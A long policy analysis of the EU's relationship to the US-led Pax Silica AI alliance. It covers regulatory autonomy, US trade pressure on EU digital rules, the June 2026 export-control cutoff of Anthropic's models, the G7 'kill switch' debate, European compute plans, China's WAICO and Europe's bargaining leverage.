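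The EU could contest his meaning of the phrase. One chapter of the AI Act, "Measures in support of innovation", requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. European officials could present the whole act as a pro-innovation framework by arguing that hospitals and banks will buy AI sooner if they trust it. American officials would probably disagree, but the working group's name would not prove them right.

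### The AI Opportunity statement

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from the June 2026 summit, gives the best idea of what the United States wants from such a group. Other names for it include "Declaration on AI Opportunity", which Helberg used, and "Joint Statement on AI Opportunities", which appears in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

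The first of the statement's three priorities is "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation". Under that heading, the signatories support policies that advance innovation and investment, and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and citizens can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The other two priorities are cooperation on supply chains, including joint exports of AI technology, and help for private industry through investment, data centres and both open and closed AI models.

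The statement supports the second step of the European argument because it shows that the organisers of Pax Silica already treat AI regulation as part of innovation policy. But the signatories do not promise to repeal or delay any law, or criticise strict regulation. MLex's summary, that they chose growth over strict rules, is stronger than the text but close to how Helberg presented it. He told the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*.

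Thirty-five governments signed the statement, according to both ITIF and ORF America. The State Department published the full list on 26 June. The UAE has said it signed, and Japan very likely did too, since its foreign ministry published the text.

The EU probably did not sign the statement on regulation. The European Commission announced only one signature that week, on the Pax Silica Declaration, and Landau named the EU only as a new signatory of that declaration. The Council's mandate was for joining Pax Silica, and there is no indication that the Commission asked for separate approval to sign the statement.

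Any EU country that signed the statement individually would still have to apply the AI Act. But its government also votes in the Council on amendments to the act, and Washington could remind it of the statement before a vote.

EU officials kept the same tone after the summit. At a UN-backed conference on AI in July, the EU warned in a statement of a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technological progress at any cost, a view far from Helberg's "lens of opportunity". The warning appears in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an account by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

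### The quarrel over digital rules in 2025

The American campaign began within weeks of President Trump's return to office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, which the Associated Press (2025) called a rebuke to European efforts. eWeek reported that he singled out the DSA and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He also asked Europeans to approach AI "with optimism rather than trepidation". Helberg echoed him in Congress a year later, saying that the United States believed in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation".

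In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose a code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission published it in July anyway, and most of the large American developers signed, though Meta refused.

The EU and the United States seemed to settle part of the dispute in their joint trade statement of 21 August 2025. The United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. Both sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not say which rules they meant. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge large internet firms for carrying their traffic. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA, and the Commission maintained that these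 laws had never been part of the deal.

Four days later Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their access to American chips. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its own territory. Trump had linked chips to digital rules more than three months before Pax Silica existed.

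In early September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law for favouring its own services in online advertising. Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed the fine for several days because its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. American pressure evidently figured in the Commission's deliberations, though it did not prevent the fine.

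US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that November that the United States could lower its tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU reconsidered its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail.

### December 2025 and after

The dispute was at its worst in the month Pax Silica began. On 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. On 16 December, four days after the first Pax Silica summit, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU did not change course, and named Siemens, SAP and the AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

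On 23 December the State Department, which also runs Pax Silica, barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from the United States. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Breton had a leading role in drafting the DSA. The Commission condemned the bans and said it would respond if necessary to "defend our regulatory autonomy". EU governments used the same phrase about the San Francisco Declaration the following November.

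American officials kept up the pressure in 2026. Reuters reported in February that the State Department had instructed its diplomats to lobby against foreign laws on how American technology companies handle data, partly because such laws could interfere with AI services. In July, the Commission still maintained that its legislation was not open to negotiation.

These events leave little doubt that Washington treats EU digital rules as trade barriers, which is the best-supported step in the European argument. The evidence is stronger for the DMA and the DSA than for the AI Act. American officials have criticised the AI Act and opposed its code of practice, but they have aimed most of their threats and sanctions at platform rules.

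The EU mostly kept enforcing its laws, although cautiously. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the DMA, about 1.5% of the legal maximum of roughly $39 billion. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how much of that restraint was due to Washington. The Commission may also have wanted a modest first fine that would survive in court.

### Did the June signature change anything?

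The Commission can point out that it signed the founding declaration in June without giving up any law, and that it has continued to regulate AI as a member of Pax Silica. Its new power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. The ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026).

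Five months is a short time in which to test this objection, though, and the test was easy because the *Pax Silica Declaration* contains nothing on AI regulation beyond a remark that trustworthy systems are essential. The San Francisco Declaration, by contrast, would bring the EU into a group focused on policy.

South Korea is a more informative case because it has signed both declarations and has its own broad AI law. The law took effect in January 2026, six weeks after Korea signed the founding declaration. Korea has also faced American pressure over its plans to regulate online platforms. In November 2025, before Pax Silica existed, it promised in trade talks not to discriminate against American companies.

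Signing the founding declaration did not earn the United Kingdom much goodwill from the United States. A few days later, the United States suspended a separate technology agreement with the UK, reportedly over disputes that included Britain's tax on digital services.

### Europe's own reasons for easing the AI Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed, so the alliance cannot have caused the delay. Europe had its own reasons for it. The committees writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which left companies unsure how to comply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Many European politicians also feared that strict rules were making the EU less competitive.

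This reply is convincing about Pax Silica but less so about American pressure in general. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission was considering the changes under pressure from both technology companies and the US government. Their influence is hard to separate because both sought similar changes. In the week of Vance's Paris speech, for example, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. It said, correctly, that member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree on the proposal, but critics noticed the timing.

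### What common standards could offer

Cooperation on AI policy could also help European companies. A German company whose software finds tumours in medical scans may have to prove the software's accuracy separately to regulators in the EU, Japan and the United States. If those regulators accepted the same tests, the company would pay for only one set of trials. Small companies would gain most, because testing costs about the same however many copies a company sells.

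Common tests would not necessarily weaken the AI Act, because regulators can agree on how to measure a system's error rate while each sets its own limit. The EU would lose freedom only if the partners also agreed on the limit or on which systems need no testing. The San Francisco signatories have not announced plans for common tests, limits or exemptions, so both the benefit and the danger are speculative.

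### How much pressure a signature would add

The last step in the European argument is the weakest. Trump, Lutnick and the US Trade Representative all put pressure on the EU without using Pax Silica, and they can do so through tariffs, visa bans and control over chip exports. A working group adds little to that power, and the EU would face the same threats if it refused to sign.

Signing could still make it harder for the EU to answer American criticism of the AI Act. When American officials attack the Act now, the Commission can call this foreign interference in EU law. If the EU had endorsed "pro-innovation policy frameworks", those officials could say they were only asking it to keep its word. They could also raise the matter at every meeting of the group, in front of partners such as Japan and India that regulate AI more lightly. This pressure might occasionally sway the Commission, which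 is already divided over how hard to enforce its laws.

European negotiators could easily reduce this risk by asking for a footnote on regulatory autonomy. The Commission's assurance on the subject in June appeared only in its own statement to the Council. The San Francisco signatories accepted a footnote on the meaning of SI, so they could presumably accept this one too. If Washington refused, the member states would have more reason to worry than the declaration's present wording gives them.

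## Europe's dependence on American AI

The EU can fine an American company whose AI breaks European rules, but it cannot make the company keep its models running in Europe if the US government orders it to stop. Washington gave such an order in June 2026, eleven days before the EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

### What technological sovereignty means

*European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (European Commission, 2026) defines technological sovereignty, also called digital sovereignty, as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while relying less on any single foreign supplier. The Commission published the document on 3 June with a package of proposed laws on chips, cloud computing and AI.

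Self-sufficiency would mean making everything at home, which no country manages in AI. A country could be far from self-sufficient but still fairly sovereign if it bought its chips from Korea, Japan and the United States and could replace any of these suppliers within months. The Commission writes that sovereignty "does not mean isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling", but it also wants progress towards a "full European technology stack", which comes close to self-sufficiency. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, considers it an open question whether Europe must own the key companies or can share sovereignty with partners, and if so, with which ones.

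The EU can have regulatory autonomy without technological sovereignty. In June 2026 the AI Act already imposed duties on American developers of new general-purpose models, but it gave the EU no way to restore a model that the US government had ordered offline. A country could also build all its own AI and still give up regulatory autonomy by promising in a trade treaty not to regulate it.

### How much Europe relies on foreign technology

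The EU gets more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property from non-EU providers, according to the Commission. That figure overstates the EU's dependence on the United States because it includes Asian hardware.

European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while the American companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70%. Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, put member states' agreements with the American cloud giants at €10.8 billion or more. The Commission's recent purchase of "sovereign" cloud services was worth €180 million.

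The EU makes about 10% of the world's chips, but few of them are the kind used to train large AI models. For that kind, Europe depends on American designs, above all Nvidia's, and on factories in Taiwan. American export controls can apply to both the designs and the factories.

Market shares for AI models are harder to find. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The count is dated, but Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) still concluded in October that the EU lacked the chips, infrastructure and models to compete on equal terms.

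Europe would feel the loss of American chips more slowly than the loss of American models. If Washington stopped chip exports, European data centres would keep running on the chips they had and fall behind over several years. A company that uses an American model over the internet can lose access to it within hours.

### The June 2026 restrictions

The American developer Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to selected users, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The model is very good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who repair systems and people who attack them.

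At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

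Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, as the company understood it, officials issued the directive because they believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could check.

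| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Commission presents its sovereignty package; EU ambassadors approve joining Pax Silica |
| 12 June | Commerce orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders discuss access to American models at Évian, France |
| 23 June | EU signs the Pax Silica Declaration |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 only |
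| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The EU thus joined an alliance on AI supply chains while its citizens could not legally use the leading partner's best public model.

### The legal basis and the powers Washington kept

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It does not have to change its published regulations first, so it can act within hours. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter:

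- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were doubtful. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian spies was also a weak basis for cutting off a Belgian hospital. An Anthropic customer with employees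 in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the controls ended within weeks, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he kept the right to restore them if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. In the part of his letter that Fox Business quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of the risks and did not concede that the department had lacked the power to act.

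Washington can also delay a model without a formal order. In June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order signed that month set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before releasing them to trusted partners. European customers have no say in how long these delays last.

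### The "kill switch" debate at the G7

Europeans had worried for some time about a "kill switch", a foreign government's power to shut off technology that another country relies on. ECFR's *Get over your X*, a think-tank plan for leaving American technology, had already described a scenario in which Trump orders restrictions on foreign access to American digital services in November 2026. The real order came five months before that date.

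The G7 leaders met three days after the shut-off. They had previously focused mostly on regulation and safety pledges, but according to Li (2026), in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, the debate turned to who may use the most powerful systems and whether governments can switch them off. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported a promise of closer coordination but no finished scheme.

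French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu concluded that week that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners". In the European Parliament, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argued for digital independence in a debate on the sovereignty package. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) said the cut-off had confirmed Europe's fears.

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argued that those fears were overblown. He wrote that officials panicked over an alleged jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other tool. He also argued that a government trying to coerce its allies would not start by shutting down some of its most profitable companies. His argument about motive has merit, since Americans lost access to the models too and nobody in Washington linked the order to European policy.

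The June order showed that Washington could cut off a model within hours, on a legal theory that surprised specialists, but it is weak evidence that Washington would do so to punish Europe. That power can still be dangerous, even if its first use was clumsy. Meyers mentions the deliberate American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which cut judges off from electronic payments and other services. Trump had also threatened in August 2025 to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules he disliked.

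### The case for joining more closely

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded to the shut-off by asking for a closer partnership with the United States. "The U.S. and EU need to be strong partners in AI", she told G7 leaders and technology executives on 17 June, Hürriyet Daily News reported. She also praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly. One of those efforts had caused the shut-off five days earlier.

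Her proposal had three parts, according to the Greek outlet To Manifesto. Europe and the United States, including their best laboratories, would cooperate on using AI in health care and industry. They would prepare for machines that are better than people at almost everything, and guard against malicious use. They would also cooperate on testing new models, which the United States does through voluntary checks and the EU partly through law. She compared this to aviation, where both sides test aircraft before anyone flies in them. The machines described in the second part are close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which makes it harder to believe that the Commission objects to the idea behind the State Department's term.

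Supporters of closer ties argue that Europe needs the best models now and cannot build equivalents for years, and that Washington will give more reliable access to governments it trusts. They also argue that the United States needs Europe, because the two together make up 70% of the world market, by von der Leyen's figure, and their financial systems are connected. For example, a bank in Frankfurt that cannot use the best tools for finding software flaws could become a problem for a bank in New York.

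Some critics of the sovereignty package share the first premise. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* called joining Pax Silica the right move and warned that the proposed cloud law could deprive governments of American AI where quality matters most.

Events so far have not supported the second premise. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior official for digital policy, signed for the EU on 23 June. According to Reiners, his first request was for guarantees of future access to American chips and models, and he did not get even an informal one. Access to Fable was restored a week after the signing for everyone, whether or not their governments had signed anything.

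European institutions still had to ask American companies for access to their most sensitive models. In early July the Commission was talking to Anthropic about access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that secure important software. A Commission spokesperson told Axios that it could use GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

### The case that joining deepens the dependence

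Critics in France and elsewhere conclude from the same dependence that Europe should buy less from America. They assume that Washington can take back any access it grants. On that assumption, each hospital or ministry that builds its work around an American model makes the next threat to withdraw access more powerful, because switching becomes slower and more expensive. Part of France's case against signing in June was that an alliance that spreads American technology among its members would add to the problem.

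*America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), a Euronews opinion piece by Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, describes Europe as becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". Lagodinsky still recommends a strategy of cooperation, and few European politicians want a complete break.

Neither Pax Silica text obliges anyone to buy American technology, and European companies were buying it long before the alliance existed. The critics' premise that signing the declaration increases purchases is therefore weak. Refusing to sign would not have given these companies a European model as good as Fable. The critics' argument is stronger against large new contracts with American suppliers than against signing the declaration.

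The two positions can also be combined. Von der Leyen herself wants to make sure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical digital infrastructure. Heiber (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the phrase when criticising the package's barriers to American firms. Two days before her call for a partnership, von der Leyen (2026) said in *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa* that Europe wanted its own AI future, together with trusted partners. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were coming to much the same conclusion, that they should join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where possible, and build alternatives to the rest.

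### Helberg's answer to digital sovereignty

Helberg, in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, calls a national AI stack for every country "backward and counterproductive". He pictures forty governments each paying for their own cloud, model and national champion in markets too small to support them. They all fall behind together while American firms invent the next product, a result he calls "synchronized mediocrity". He thinks the sovereignty worth having is the ability to create something new that other countries need.

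His main example is 5G. The United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment, so American companies bought the equipment from allies and focused on the software and services that run over the networks. He describes Pax Silica as a "coalition of capabilities" based on the same logic, in which one partner contributes computing power, another minerals and a third talent or capital.

Helberg's economic argument is sound for small countries that would each copy the same product, but the EU is a market of 450 million people. The Commission also wants to diversify among trusted partners, so much of his criticism does not apply to it. The 5G example supports the European case. American operators could choose between Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, and their governments had not just ordered them to stop serving Americans. Washington also worked hard to keep the Chinese supplier Huawei out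 of American networks because it did not want to depend on a company that a rival government could control. Reiners fairly complains that Helberg never addresses why Europe is pursuing sovereignty.

### European computing power

Europe's most ambitious plan is to build AI gigafactories, very large data centres where European developers could train models under EU law. Each would have at least the computing power of 75,000 advanced AI chips. They would add to 19 smaller "AI factories", which are gradually opening.

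A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice:

75,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^19 operations per second

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which one gigafactory could repeat in about 15 days. That would be a big step for Europe, but the model dates from 2024 and many users would share the gigafactory. The American company xAI already had about 200,000 AI chips at its Memphis site in 2025.

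The Commission estimates that Europe needs €120 billion more for semiconductors, about €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and another €100 billion for cloud and AI projects, including the gigafactories. Most of this money has yet to be raised. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the figures are mostly targets for attracting investment. In June the Commission was only about to invite bids for the gigafactories, which it wants to be "immune to foreign interference".

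European AI gigafactories would remain vulnerable to a US cutoff if they ran on Nvidia chips. When the European Commission bought sovereign cloud services, it found no European firm that could do without hardware under non-European control. A gigafactory would still reduce the risk, because Washington could block new deliveries of chips but could not easily disable those already installed.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would have governments sort their cloud services into four levels of protection, with the strictest for the most sensitive work. The Commission expects it to exclude foreign providers from 1% to 10% of government cloud contracts. Meyers doubts that protecting such a small share would prevent serious disruption in a cut-off, and the rest of the economy would be as exposed as before.

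### European and Chinese models

Europe has several well-known AI developers. Europe Sun's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders* names France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn and Britain's Synthesia. Black Forest Labs is best known for images and Synthesia for video. Mistral is the closest to a general competitor of OpenAI or Anthropic, though it is much smaller.

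A European company may not need the strongest model. Software that sorts insurance claims or translates manuals can run on a weaker one, and if the weights are free to download, no government can switch the model off remotely. Keeping such a model as a backup would be a sensible precaution, even if it did the work less well. This would help least in cybersecurity, where a defender whose model is weaker than the attacker's may miss a flaw that the attacker finds.

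Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. Reiners considers Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable to American models and much cheaper to run, and he fears that Europeans will find them irresistible. Neither an American nor a Chinese order could cut off a company's access to a version it had already downloaded. The company would still rely on Chinese developers for improvements, and would have to check the model for security problems and political bias.

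### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, as well as Kazakhstan, which had signed the Pax Silica Declaration three weeks earlier. The following month, the State Department drafted its warning that partners could not belong to both camps.

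WAICO's tasks include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

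It is unclear whether China invited the EU, and there is no public record of a separate invitation. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said on 17 June, during the G7 summit, that the organisation would be open to all countries (Quartz, 2026), but this was a general welcome, and the EU is not a country. According to the Hungarian site Ludovika, China had sent the founding text only to states invited in the first round, and the emphasis on the Global South suggested that Beijing was not counting on richer countries.

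Joining WAICO would do little to improve Europe's access to chips or advanced models. The organization could influence standards, but its published aims include no guaranteed supply of either. Joining would also anger Washington while Europe still depends on the US for both. Analysts at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, saw more aspiration than impact in China's bid for leadership, but urged Europe to pay attention because Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, was a founding member of WAICO.

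### How much bargaining power Europe has

Europe's strongest asset is ASML's lithography monopoly, but a threat to withhold the company's machines would be credible only in an extreme crisis. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries to the factories that make American-designed chips, ASML would lose its best customers and Europe would soon be short of those chips too. Washington could also retaliate, because the machines contain American parts.

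The European market is easier to use as leverage. American technology companies want access to its 450 million consumers, and the law firm Steptoe notes that they often adapt their products worldwide to EU rules. But the United States can answer with tariffs, as it has on steel. Meyers thinks Europe's technological dependence is so one-sided that a hostile American administration has little need to consider how Europe might respond. He would invest in products that the rest of the world cannot do without, which is close to Helberg's advice.

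Pax Silica gives Europe a smaller but more practical kind of leverage, because Washington wants European signatures. France used this leverage. According to Reiners, it lifted its objections in June after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines. Informal guarantees offer little protection in a dispute, but Viola got less. By the time he asked for access to chips and models, the Council had already approved the signature and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands were joining in their own right, so American officials had little reason to make concessions.

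In November the EU had another chance to ask for a guarantee of access, since the first ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration without the EU. Its reported demands did not include one, though negotiators may have raised it privately.

The EU could ask Washington to agree in advance that the next emergency order will exempt European hospitals, banks and power companies that meet agreed security standards. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June is a precedent, since it let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos while the wider ban continued. A promise never to restrict any model would be unrealistic, because Washington will want to act quickly if it believes a model is dangerous.
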